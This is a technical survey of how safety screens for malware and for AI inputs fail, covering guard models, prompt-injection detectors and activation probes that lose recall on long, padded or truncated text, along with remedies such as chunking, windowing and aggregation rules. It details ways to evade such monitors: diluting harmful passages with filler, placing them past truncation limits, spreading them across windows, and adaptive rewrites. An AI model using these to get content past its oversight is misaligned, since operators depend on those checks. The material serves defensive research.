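A 1% false alarm rate is too high for many products, and Incer and colleagues show that a monotone classifier loses recall quickly at lower rates. One version caught 59% of malware at a 0.75% false alarm rate, and another caught 37% at 0.24%. Fleshman and colleagues' figures imply that their non-negative MalConv flagged roughly one harmless file in ten, about the same as the ordinary version.

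The evidence for certified voting is weaker. Ponte and colleagues set the ordinary detectors to a 1% false alarm rate but left the certified ones at a simple majority vote, because they thought changing the threshold might invalidate the certificates. Huang and colleagues' proof allows an adjustable threshold, so someone could compare the two kinds of detector at the same false alarm rate. The ordinary decision trees in EXE-Bench were already close to perfect at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Giri and colleagues' implied false alarm rate of 0.25% looks better than the other certified results, but their undefended model did almost as well on the same easy test set.

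Random deletion is also slow. The times in the table are for 100 copies, and Ponte and colleagues estimate that a certificate would need about 4,000. Window voting is fast enough, but nobody has yet shown that it works at production false alarm rates.

Microsoft's deployment shows that monotone classifiers can already be used alongside ordinary ones. They still need regular retraining. When Incer and colleagues trained one on data up to March 2013 and tested it on files from June 2014, its recall had fallen from 57% to 44% and its false alarm rate had risen from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary classifier's performance also deteriorated badly over the same period.

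### Repacking and rewriting

Besides adding content to a program, attackers can pack it, which means compressing or encrypting it inside another program that unpacks it when it runs. The packed file no longer contains every feature of the original, so the monotone proof doesn't apply. Nearly all its bytes are different too, so it isn't covered by any certificate based on windows or byte edits. Contestants in the evasion competitions were already compressing their malware, and Fleshman and colleagues explicitly exclude packing from their claims.

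Watching the program run avoids some of these problems. Several of Incer and colleagues' features come from a sandbox, where a packed program still has to open files and start processes. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to a log of a program's actions. Each new line can raise the estimated chance of harm but never lower it, so malware can't offset harmful actions by adding harmless ones. Malware can still evade this defence by detecting the sandbox and doing nothing while it is there.

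Fleshman and colleagues argue that blocking the easiest attacks is worthwhile even if others remain. They cite a survey in which nine out of ten studies of evading PDF malware detectors used attacks that only added content. If adding content no longer works, attackers have to remove or rewrite something, which takes more effort and may break the malware.

The amount of extra effort depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues point out that criminals who rent malware may not have its source code, so they would find it hard to remove an import. The malware's developer could do it much more easily. Packing is also easy for anyone with a ready-made tool, though it may leave traces that a monotone classifier can count as evidence of harm.

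Microsoft's figure of 200,000 devices a month suggests that the easy attacks are common enough to be worth stopping. It isn't proof, because it doesn't separate malware disguised with harmless features from malware that the other classifiers missed for different reasons.

The case is strongest for adding a monotone classifier to an ordinary one and flagging a file if either classifier does. In Incer and colleagues' test, the pair caught nearly as much unaltered malware as the ordinary classifier alone at about the same false alarm rate, so the addition would be worthwhile even if it made evasion only modestly harder. Random deletion is harder to justify because it takes seconds per file to rule out evasion through changes of about a hundred bytes, and an attacker can exceed that limit by adding more bytes.

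## How long inputs weaken text screens

Truncation and dilution both weaken text screens on long documents, as they weakened malware classifiers on padded files. A higher reading limit fixes only truncation, so a designer has to find out which problem a screen has.

### Tokens and context length

Language models read text as tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token averages about four characters of English, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), but the number varies a lot. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on screening software packages for malicious code, counts two tokens in "Hello World" and six in a scrambled variable name of seven characters.

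A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including its own instructions. Many large language models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, but small classifiers accept far fewer. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI system will read. The detectors accepted roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens at a time.

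If a text is too long for a screen to process whole, the screen can split it, cut it short or skip it, much as an antivirus scanner can with an oversized file. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a document that fits within one model's limit may exceed another's, even if both limits are the same number of tokens.

### Text beyond the cut-off

kNNGuard is a screen that compares each new prompt with 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and checks which ones it most resembles. It makes the comparison twice. One branch uses the internal states of a language model, and the other uses a sentence encoder, a small network that summarises a text as a list of numbers. The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens.

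Ronchetti (2026) tested kNNGuard on longer inputs in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. In one task, the screen had to decide whether a passage supported the answer to a question. The passage came first, so the encoder cut off the question and answer in 61% to 66% of medium-length inputs (257 to 1,000 tokens) and in all the longer ones.

Removing the cut-off didn't help. An encoder that read the whole input still did about as well as guessing, and the original had done no better on short inputs it could read in full. Ronchetti concludes that summaries of this kind are too coarse to show whether an answer follows from a passage.

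Truncation weakened detection much less on a second task, recognising harmful prompts. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the encoder ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 76% to 81% of the time, even though it processed only the beginning. The harmful content ran throughout the harmful prompts, so the first 256 tokens were about as informative as the middle or the end. The measured effect of truncation therefore depends heavily on where harmful content appears in the test documents.

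The other branch read every token and did worse. Its success rate on the same ranking test fell from 74% for short prompts to 55% for long ones. A model's internal states change with the length of the input, so the states for long prompts did not resemble those for the short examples. Giving the screen a separate set of long examples raised the success rate to 72%. Ronchetti attributes much of the remaining loss to dilution, since the branch used a single state to represent thousands of tokens. Combining readings from several points in the prompt raised the rate to 83%.

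### Whether a screen can tell that it missed something

In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) studied Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as how urgent a message is. Laya has a fixed input limit, as many safety screens do, though it isn't a safety screen itself. The question, possible answers and text share 512 tokens, which left 444 to 485 for the text in the five tasks tested. Laya drops any text beyond the limit and answers as usual.

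The researchers placed one decisive passage at different points in documents of 1,800 tokens. When the passage came after the cut-off, Laya was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for random guessing. Its average confidence was 57% whether the passage came before or after the cut-off.

A version retrained on long documents was more confident but no better at detecting that the passage had been cut. It answered 59% of the requests with the missing passage with at least 90% confidence, and 65% of those answers were wrong. A system that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would have let most of these requests through without review.

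Laya also flags texts it has cut. The flag appeared in every case where the passage was lost, but in two-thirds of the flagged requests the passage was within the limit, so Laya had processed it. That share depends on how Khan and T built their documents and would differ in real traffic. The flag is based only on the text's length, so it can't show whether the missing part mattered. Khan and T therefore recommend screening flagged texts again with a higher limit or another method instead of simply rejecting them.

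Their ordinary test data would not have exposed the problem, because none of the 1,221 texts was long enough to be truncated. They advise operators to count how many live inputs exceed the limit.

Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens improved Laya's overall accuracy by only 6 points, because Laya also made many errors on text within the limit. It was right 60% of the time when the decisive passage opened the document, but only 38% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate came first. A higher limit adds no processing time for short texts. For texts long enough to fill the limit, a batch of eight took 0.2 seconds at 512 tokens and 3 seconds at 4,096.

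Training on long documents helped much more with passages inside the limit, where accuracy was 68%, compared with 41% for a version trained only on short texts. It made no difference to passages beyond the limit. The benefit also depended on the surrounding text. In a separate test with nothing cut, the benefit was 19 points when the filler was office boilerplate like that in the training data and 13 points when it was encyclopaedia sentences. There was no benefit when the filler resembled the texts Laya normally judges.

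### How LongGuard measured dilution

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) is the most thorough test of dilution in AI screens so far. It covers 13 guards, which are language models trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Two of them were tested at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations.

The researchers took short labelled passages from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded them with text from English Wikipedia. They had first removed any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guards flagged as unsafe. This produced 30,400 documents, with lengths doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. Because the added text was harmless, the correct verdict did not change with length.

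Recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest documents, with falls ranging from 15 to 86 points. The share of harmless documents that the guards correctly passed fell by only about 1 point on average, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have seen little sign of the drop in recall.

Chen and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if the software couldn't interpret it. On the longest documents, this happened in 6% to 40% of cases for four of the models. An unreadable verdict is less dangerous than a mistaken "safe", because the operator can detect it and block the input or check it again.

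Longer documents might be harder to screen simply because they are long. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues made another set of documents that were just as long but contained no harmless filler, only the harmful passage repeated to fill the space.

| What fills the document | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage and harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
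| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

These averages cover the 13 models, using the strict setting for any model that had two. Length alone seems to account for about a third of the fall, and dilution for most of the rest. Recall also fell as the harmful passage's share of the text shrank. For prompts, recall was 74% when the passage made up at least half of the words and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%.

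The control doesn't isolate dilution perfectly. If a guard processes some parts of a document poorly, it has many more chances to detect a passage repeated throughout the document than one that appears only once. Chen and colleagues found that position did affect recall, so some of the 33-point difference between the two falls may come from position and not from the passage's share of the text.

### Attention and the score margin

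Guards are built on transformers, the usual design for language models. When a transformer produces its verdict, it gives each token in the input a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. It calculates them from a score for each token with a formula called softmax:

weight of token i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j.

Suppose one harmful token scores 5 and every harmless token scores 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the harmful token's weight among n harmless ones is 148 / (148 + n). It gets 60% of the attention with 100 harmless tokens, but only 1.5% with 10,000. To get 60% again, it would need a score of about 9.6.

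*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that important tokens keep a fixed share of attention only if the lead in their attention scores over other tokens grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A real model has many layers and can learn larger leads, so the formula doesn't determine how much a long input will weaken a particular guard.

Chen and colleagues measured how much attention six guard models gave to a harmful passage in documents of different lengths. As the documents grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. When copies of the passage filled the document, attention to it rose.

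They also measured the margin, which is the guard's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A guard flags the input if the margin is positive. For example, if a short document scores 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the margin is 3 and the guard flags it. If filler changes the scores to 2 and 2.5, the margin is −0.5 and the document passes. The average margin shrank in all six guards when the filler was harmless, but there was no general decline when the filler was copies.

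After the researchers controlled for length, attention still correlated with margin (0.65), and margin with recall (0.83). To test whether these links were causal, Chen and colleagues changed what the guards could see in documents of at least 8,192 words. Hiding everything except the harmful passage and the guard's own instructions raised recall from 48% to 70%, while showing the same amount of filler instead of the passage lowered it to 24%. Shortening the input therefore helped only when the harmful passage was kept. The 24% also shows that the guards sometimes gave the right verdict without seeing the passage, so recall is an imperfect measure of whether they detected it.

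Another experiment increased attention to the harmful passage in 5% of the transformer's attention heads, the units that each calculate their own attention weights. These heads gave the passage far more attention per word than the filler, at every length. Multiplying their attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads affects the verdict, but boosting it raised recall much less than removing the filler did.

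### Judging pieces separately or sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues turned these findings into two repairs, neither of which requires retraining the guard.

Chunked detection splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each one separately, and flags the whole text if the guard classifies any piece as unsafe. A harmful 50-word passage makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word document but about 20% of a 256-word piece.

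Attention-head sharpening divides the scores in the selected heads by a number less than 1 before applying softmax. In the example above, dividing by 0.5 doubles the harmful token's score to 10, and its weight among 10,000 harmless tokens rises from 1.5% to 69%. The method doesn't require knowing in advance where the harm is, but it works only if those heads already score harmful tokens higher than the rest.

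Both repairs take their settings from a table, based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply. The guard first classifies the whole text as usual. An "unsafe" verdict stands, so neither repair can clear text the guard has already flagged.

The researchers tested the repairs on five sets of long texts, including two sets of attacks designed for long prompts. They scored the attack sets by recall alone and the other three by F1.

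| Average for six guards | No repair | Chunked detection | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the five sets | 61.8% | 83.6% | 74.3% |
| False alarm rate, LongGuard documents | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed, 256 words | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens processed, 32,768 words | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

Chunked detection improved guards by about 22 points on average and sharpening by about 13, but the gains were uneven. Chunking improved two guards by 40 points each. Two others already handled long texts well. Chunking lowered one of them by 0.1 points and raised the other by less than 2, and sharpening raised each by less than 2. An operator should therefore measure how much a guard loses on long texts before adopting either method.

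The main drawback of chunking is false alarms. With 512-word pieces, the guards wrongly flagged 14% of harmless 256-word documents, which fit in one piece, and 35% of 32,768-word ones, which take 64. A 0.4% chance of each extra piece of filler setting off the guard would produce about the same increase. With 64-word pieces, the false alarm rate on the longest documents reached 75%.

All these rates are far too high for a real service. Ordinary traffic should cause fewer alarms per piece, because many of the harmless passages came from benchmarks designed to look harmful. But the Wikipedia filler had already passed a check by several guards, so unscreened ordinary text could cause more alarms than the filler did.

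*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector that scores short overlapping windows of an email. A threshold low enough to catch every attack flagged 0.2% of harmless 20-word texts and 29.6% of harmless 2,000-word ones. The paper suggests using different thresholds for texts of different lengths.

Sharpening adds fewer false alarms and less computation, but the operator needs access to the guard's internals, which chunking doesn't require.

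### How much synthetic documents prove

When a harmful passage is inserted into a Wikipedia article, the change of subject might make it easier to spot than in a real text, where the harmful part fits its surroundings. But harmful content often runs through a whole text, as in Ronchetti's long prompts, and is then less diluted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their main evidence is synthetic and call for tests on naturally occurring conversations.

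They repeated the experiment with other kinds of filler. Recall fell by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia. Both repairs helped in every case. The effect therefore doesn't depend on English encyclopaedia articles, though the harmful passages were still inserted into the filler.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine prompt injection detectors on more realistic documents. They planted instructions in long papers, résumés, email threads and code reviews, some generated by AI and some real. Most of the detectors either missed a large share of the attacks or flagged a large share of the harmless documents, and the pattern was the same for real documents. The result shows that these detectors work badly on long documents, but not that dilution is the reason. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate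 the effects of dilution from those of position.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, made that diagnosis more directly by scoring each planted instruction by itself and then inside 60 legal contracts. Six of their eleven detectors recognised at least half of the plainly worded instructions when these appeared alone, and left most of the original contracts unflagged. Depending on the detector, these six caught the instructions they had recognised 2% to 99% of the time once these were inside a contract. The detectors read the contracts in windows of 512 or 2,048 tokens, so splitting a text into windows of that size doesn't always prevent dilution.

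Most of the detectors failed to recognise many of the other planted instructions even in isolation. Splitting the input into smaller pieces can't fix those failures, so the detector needs better training or replacement. Any developer can easily score the same passage alone and in context to find out whether the detector misses it because of the surrounding text or can't recognise it at all, before spending money on a repair.

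The contracts also show that testing with synthetic filler can badly understate false alarms. Four of the eleven detectors flagged between 43% and 100% of the unaltered contracts, which are full of instructions.

Some evidence suggests that the harmful share of an input is not all that matters. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that look up documents and add them to a user's question. Adding harmless documents changed five guards' verdicts on harmful questions in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24%. Nearly three-quarters of these changes were from right to wrong.

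A single document caused most of the effect, and using ten made little further difference to most of the guards. If only the harmful share of the input mattered, ten documents should have had a much larger effect than one. The guards may still have been able to find the question because the system put it in a standard template, whereas nothing marked the passages in LongGuard. She and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Asking the guards to reason for longer, or telling them about the added documents, helped only marginally.

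LongGuard also leaves out the protected model, which reads the document after the guard. A long document might cause both to miss the same passage, which would then do no harm. Designers can't count on this, because Liu and colleagues found that language models often followed instructions buried in long documents. A fuller test would run the guard and the protected model on the same documents and count how often the guard misses a passage that the model acts on.

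## Scanning long text in windows and combining the scores

Chunked detection, from the last section, is one way to screen a long document in windows. The designer has to choose the length of the windows, how much they overlap and how to combine their scores into one verdict.

### How overlapping windows cover a text

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small open models from the company Astroware AI that label prompts safe or unsafe. For long inputs, Astroware proposes splitting the text into overlapping windows. In its main example, each window is 4,096 tokens long and starts 2,048 tokens after the start of the previous one. The model labels each window separately, and the whole input is flagged if any window is labeled unsafe.

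The distance between starting points is called the stride. Let W be the window length and s the stride, so that windows start at tokens 1, s + 1, 2s + 1 and so on. The overlap guarantees that any continuous passage up to a certain length fits wholly inside some window:

1. Take the last window that starts at or before the first token of the passage. The passage begins at most s − 1 tokens into it, because one token later the next window would have started.
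2. At least W − (s − 1) tokens of that window remain, counting the passage's first token.
3. Any continuous passage of at most W − s + 1 tokens therefore fits.

For Astroware's example, this is 4,096 − 2,048 + 1 = 2,049 tokens, or about 8,000 characters of English. Without overlap, s equals W and the guaranteed length falls to one token, because a window boundary could fall between any two adjacent tokens.

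If each window holds W tokens and starts s tokens after the previous one starts, a text of n tokens that is longer than one window needs ⌈(n − W)/s⌉ + 1 windows. For 10,000 tokens, (10,000 − 4,096)/2,048 is 2.88, which rounds up to 3, so the screen needs four passes, one per window. The first three windows reach token 8,192, and the fourth covers the remaining 1,808 tokens and overlaps the third.

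A shorter stride guarantees longer passages but costs more. These are the figures for a 10,000-token text and 4,096-token windows:

| Stride | Longest passage sure to fit | Windows | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (no overlap) | 1 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 2,048 | 2,049 | 4 | 16,144 |
| 1,024 | 3,073 | 7 | 28,432 |
| 512 | 3,585 | 13 | 53,008 |

Increasing the overlap from zero to half a window adds about 60% to the computation and gains 2,048 tokens of guaranteed coverage. The next step adds another 76% and gains 1,024 tokens. An operator can change the stride at any time without retraining the model.

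Astroware intends windowed scanning mainly for checking traffic after the fact, because four passes take longer than one. Running the windows in parallel would reduce the delay but not the amount of computation. A check after the fact can help an operator find abuse and close accounts, but it comes too late to stop the first reply.

A passage can fit inside a window and still go undetected. A 50-token passage makes up only 1.2% of a 4,096-token window, so the surrounding text can dilute its effect on the score. Astroware trained its models on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, less than a third of that window, and its published benchmarks consist of prompts rather than long documents cut into windows. Shorter windows would reduce dilution but create more chances for a false alarm.

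### Evidence that no window contains

Suppose a screen has to flag any expense report that claims more than £500 for one trip. A long report has a £300 claim on its first page and another £300 claim for the same trip on its last. The screen scans the whole report, but no window contains both claims, so it never adds them up.

The same applies to harmful text whose parts look innocent on their own. The screen may not score the parts in the same window if the span from the first to the last exceeds W − s + 1 tokens, and it never does if they lie more than a window apart. *HaloGuard 1.0* says its windows catch requests spread across an input, but they can do so only when at least one window contains enough of the request to look harmful by itself.

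A screen can score the whole text as well as its pieces. Chen and colleagues do this before chunking, though dilution makes the whole-text score less reliable. A screen could also score a summary, but Astroware points out that a summary may omit the detail that matters. An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the model's reply together, provides another chance to detect what the pieces mean in combination.

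### False alarms add up

Flagging a document when any window looks harmful causes more false alarms as documents get longer. If each of N harmless windows has a probability p of setting off the screen, and the errors are independent, the false alarm rate for the document is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each window has a 0.1% false alarm rate, a document with 100 windows has a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With Astroware's window and stride, that document would be about 207,000 tokens long, a length many current models accept.

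A false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for single prompts can make a model useless for screening books. Astroware's smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on its benchmarks. At that rate per window, a four-window document would have a 16% chance of a false alarm, and a 100-window document a 99% chance. Ordinary text should trigger fewer false alarms, since the benchmarks include many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

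The formula also works in reverse. If an operator can tolerate a false alarm rate of α per document, each window can have a rate of at most:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless documents with 100 windows each, the false-alarm rate per window would need to be about 0.01%, or one harmless window in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of data, because an operator who tested 100,000 harmless windows would expect only about ten false alarms.

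*Defusing Explosive Prompts* shows that a detector with a fixed threshold can flag far more harmless texts as they get longer. Its detector scores 15-word windows that advance by five words, and takes the highest score. It flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word texts, 58.4% of 250-word texts and all of the 2,000-word texts. In another test, a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless emails produced false alarm rates of 3.6% to 8.5% on 100-word extracts from four other collections. On full-length documents, the rate rose to 46% for Wikipedia articles and 84% for government reports, which averaged 1,335 windows each.

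The detector could still distinguish harmful documents from harmless ones. With a separate threshold for each length, strict enough to flag none of 500 harmless texts, it caught 99.8% of the attacks in 20-word texts and 96.8% in 2,000-word texts. So most of the problem was the threshold. But the detector had been trained to find one distinctive kind of planted sentence, and a stricter threshold would probably reduce recall more for harm that is harder to recognise.

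### Why window errors are correlated

The assumption that window scores are independent is convenient but usually wrong. Overlapping windows share text, so a phrase that triggers one will often trigger the next. Windows from the same document also share a subject, an author and a vocabulary, so a screen that misclassifies one page of a computer security manual as an attack is likely to misclassify others.

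Correlation between errors in the same document can greatly change the false alarm rate. Suppose 1% of harmless documents are security manuals, and the screen wrongly flags 10% of the windows in them and none elsewhere. If every document has 100 windows, the average is still 0.1% per window. The screen would flag nearly every manual and no other harmless documents, so its false alarm rate would be about 1% of documents instead of the 9.5% expected if errors were independent. But people who work with security manuals would find the service almost unusable.

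If each of a document's N windows has the same error rate p, the document's error rate is between p and N × p, however the errors are correlated. For 100 windows at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 10%. Narrowing this range requires running the screen on whole documents and counting how many it flags.

The email detector's results are consistent with this. A harmless 20-word text has two windows and a 250-word text has 48. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate would rise from 6.4% with two windows to about 80% with 48. The measured rate with 48 was 58.4%, well below that but still far too high.

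Correlation between windows also reduces how much a test proves. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, studied classifiers that recognise activities such as walking from wearable motion sensors. Increasing the overlap between test windows from zero to 75% produced almost four times as many windows, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information for comparing two classifiers. In simulations at 75% overlap, a standard calculation that treated the windows as independent found a difference between equally accurate classifiers 16.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

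Windows of text may share more or less information than sensor readings do, so those ratios don't carry over to text, but the warning still applies. From ten thousand windows taken from 50 manuals, a developer can learn a lot about those manuals but rather little about the next one.

### Mean, maximum and rolling mean

Activation probes also need a rule for combining scores, because they can score individual tokens rather than whole windows. Kramár and colleagues compared several rules in Google DeepMind's January 2026 study of cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

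For each token, the model produces a list of numbers that represents its internal state. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Call the scores u₁ to uₙ for a prompt of n tokens. Three ways to combine them are:

- **Mean:** (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.
- **Maximum:** the largest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.
- **Maximum of rolling means:** the largest value of (uₜ₋w₊₁ + … + uₜ) / w, where w is the number of tokens in a short window and t is any position where such a window can end.

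In this invented example, a harmful passage has ten tokens that score 3 each, and ordinary tokens score −1. The harmless text contains one odd token that scores 5. The rolling window is ten tokens long, and the probe flags any score above 0.

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in 20 tokens | 1.0, flagged | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | −0.96, passes | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
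| Harmless text of 1,000 tokens | −0.99, passes | 5, flagged | −0.4, passes |

The mean misses the harmful passage in the longer text, and the maximum gives a false alarm on a single odd token. The rolling mean avoids both errors here because the harmful passage is as long as the window. A three-token passage would score only (3 × 3 − 7)/10 = 0.2, and the rolling mean would miss a two-token passage.

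The study's probes were more elaborate. They passed each state through a small neural network and calculated several sets of scores in parallel, called heads. MultiMax, the study's version of the maximum rule, adds together the highest score from each head. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that uses ten-token windows and a weighted mean, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

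MultiMax takes a maximum for each pattern, as MalConv does, but only adds the maxima and never subtracts them. In a model that processes text from left to right, text added after a harmful passage doesn't change the internal states for that passage, so it can't lower the MultiMax score, much as added features can't lower a monotone classifier's score. Text added before the passage can change those states and may lower the score.

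### What happened on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them single short requests. They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by attaching whole code repositories to coding questions or harmful requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

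| Screen | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| MultiMax probe, standard version | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected rolling probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
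| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the screen | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean probe worked reasonably well on short prompts but was almost useless on long ones, where its false alarm rate was low only because it flagged hardly anything. The attention probe takes a weighted average of the whole prompt, with learned weights that favour informative tokens. This helped a little, but hundreds of thousands of tokens with small weights still outweighed the harmful ones.

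The 20-head MultiMax probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. False alarms accumulated over hundreds of thousands of tokens, just as they did over windows. This shouldn't count against maximum rules in general, since the standard version flagged 7.8%. Kramár and colleagues did better still with a probe trained on rolling windows and then used with MultiMax, which missed 1.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts.

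The threshold may again have been part of the problem. Kramár and colleagues set every probe's threshold on short prompts and used the same one on long prompts. The maximum of a million noisy scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a thousand, so a threshold that suits short prompts will often be too low for long ones. Averaging over ten tokens first smooths out isolated high scores, which may be why the rolling probe performed better. They didn't test a threshold that rises with length.

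The selected probe wrongly flagged 10 of 812 harmless prompts, or 1.2%. That sample is too small to show whether a probe meets the rates of a few hundredths of a percent that operators want. There were also few long attacks, because the researchers excluded 1,711 of 2,147 for resembling their training data. A harmful request attached to unrelated code may also stand out more than one that fits the surrounding text.

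The choice among the best probes is less certain than the table suggests. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts. The probe they selected beat the mean probe in every resampled comparison, but they couldn't distinguish it statistically from the other leading designs. The rolling probe with MultiMax had a slightly lower overall error, but they didn't choose it because its results varied much more between training runs.

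The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks in a test where the harmful purpose became clear only over several turns, compared with 63% for the mean probe and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe's ten-token window can draw on more than ten tokens of text, because each token's state can reflect everything the model has already read. In the missed attacks, either the states didn't carry enough of the earlier evidence or the probe didn't recognise it.

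### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Other research supports using something close to the maximum for long text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of using a language model's internal states to detect false statements in its answers. On one of the models, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUC points when the length limit for answers rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

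The objection to such rules is that they depend on very little evidence, so one alarming word can decide the verdict. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes of this kind raise false alarms when harmless discussions contain technical terms from chemistry or biology. Adding more harmless expert text to the training data had not solved the problem in earlier work.

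They trained probes on the average of the K highest-scoring windows instead of the single highest:

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K, where z₁ to z_K are the K highest window scores.

Averaging the K highest window scores gives the maximum when K = 1 and the mean when K equals the number of windows. He and colleagues used windows of 16 tokens and K = 8. They also penalised uneven scores in harmless training examples, so that the probe would learn not to react to isolated words. On tests about dangerous biology, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, recall was about 36% higher in relative terms than for strong earlier probes that also judge text as it arrives. The gains were much smaller on a more general set of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 in the biology tests.

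A designer who borrows this rule should check how far the windows overlap. In He et al.'s method, the windows advance one token at a time, so a single high-scoring token appears in 16 of them and can fill all eight places in the average. The eight scores can therefore all reflect the same piece of evidence, and much of the rule's effect may come from its penalty on uneven scores. Choosing windows that don't overlap would ensure that the scores come from separate parts of the text, but it would also bring back some dilution. If one window scores 0.9 and the next two highest score 0.1 each, the average of the three is 0.37, and a screen with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the harmful window.

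No aggregation rule helps much when a disturbance affects scores throughout a text. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how ordinary typing errors affect probes, reports that combining many positions limited the loss from a local disturbance to 0.5 percentage points. When the disturbance affected the whole text, even probes based on attention or a maximum lost about 3.8 points.

### Training on long prompts, or asking a larger model

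The most direct way to improve poor performance on long prompts is to train on them. In the Gemini study, an attention probe that had missed 87.9% of long attacks missed only 1.3% after such training. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the specialised chips and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected rolling probe got close to the same accuracy without long training examples, which makes it the better starting point for a team that expects to retrain often.

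A screen that uses little compute can also send its uncertain cases to one that uses more, an arrangement called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their cascade allowed prompts that scored below the lower one, flagged those that scored above the upper one, and sent those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge.

The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model screen. One cascade had a lower measured error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The most accurate combination sent about 8% of prompts to the larger model. The confidence intervals overlap for most of these settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

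A cascade can correct the probe's errors only when the probe is unsure. If a mean probe gives a long attack a very low score, the larger model never receives it. An operator should therefore fix the aggregation rule first, and send the larger model a random sample of long prompts that the probe confidently passed to find what it misses.

The study's findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker responds to the defence. The selected probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Those prompts were short, so better windows and a better aggregation rule would not have been enough to catch them.

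## Image resizing between the screen and the model

An uploaded image usually changes several times before an AI model processes it. An automated screen that checks the original file may therefore process a different picture from the one that reaches a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. A human reviewer may see a third version, because a browser or phone resizes pictures to fit the display.

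### From upload to patches

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a contract to a chatbot. These are the usual steps, though services do them in different orders and may skip some.

| Step | What the software does | How two versions can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Turns the compressed file into a grid of coloured pixels | Two decoders may produce slightly different colours, or pick different frames of an animation |
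| Orientation | Rotates the picture according to a tag that the phone stored in the file | A program that ignores the tag gets the page sideways |
| Transparency | Puts a background colour behind any transparent areas | A black logo shows up on white and vanishes on black |
| Resizing | Calculates a smaller or larger grid of pixels | Small print may be legible in only one version |
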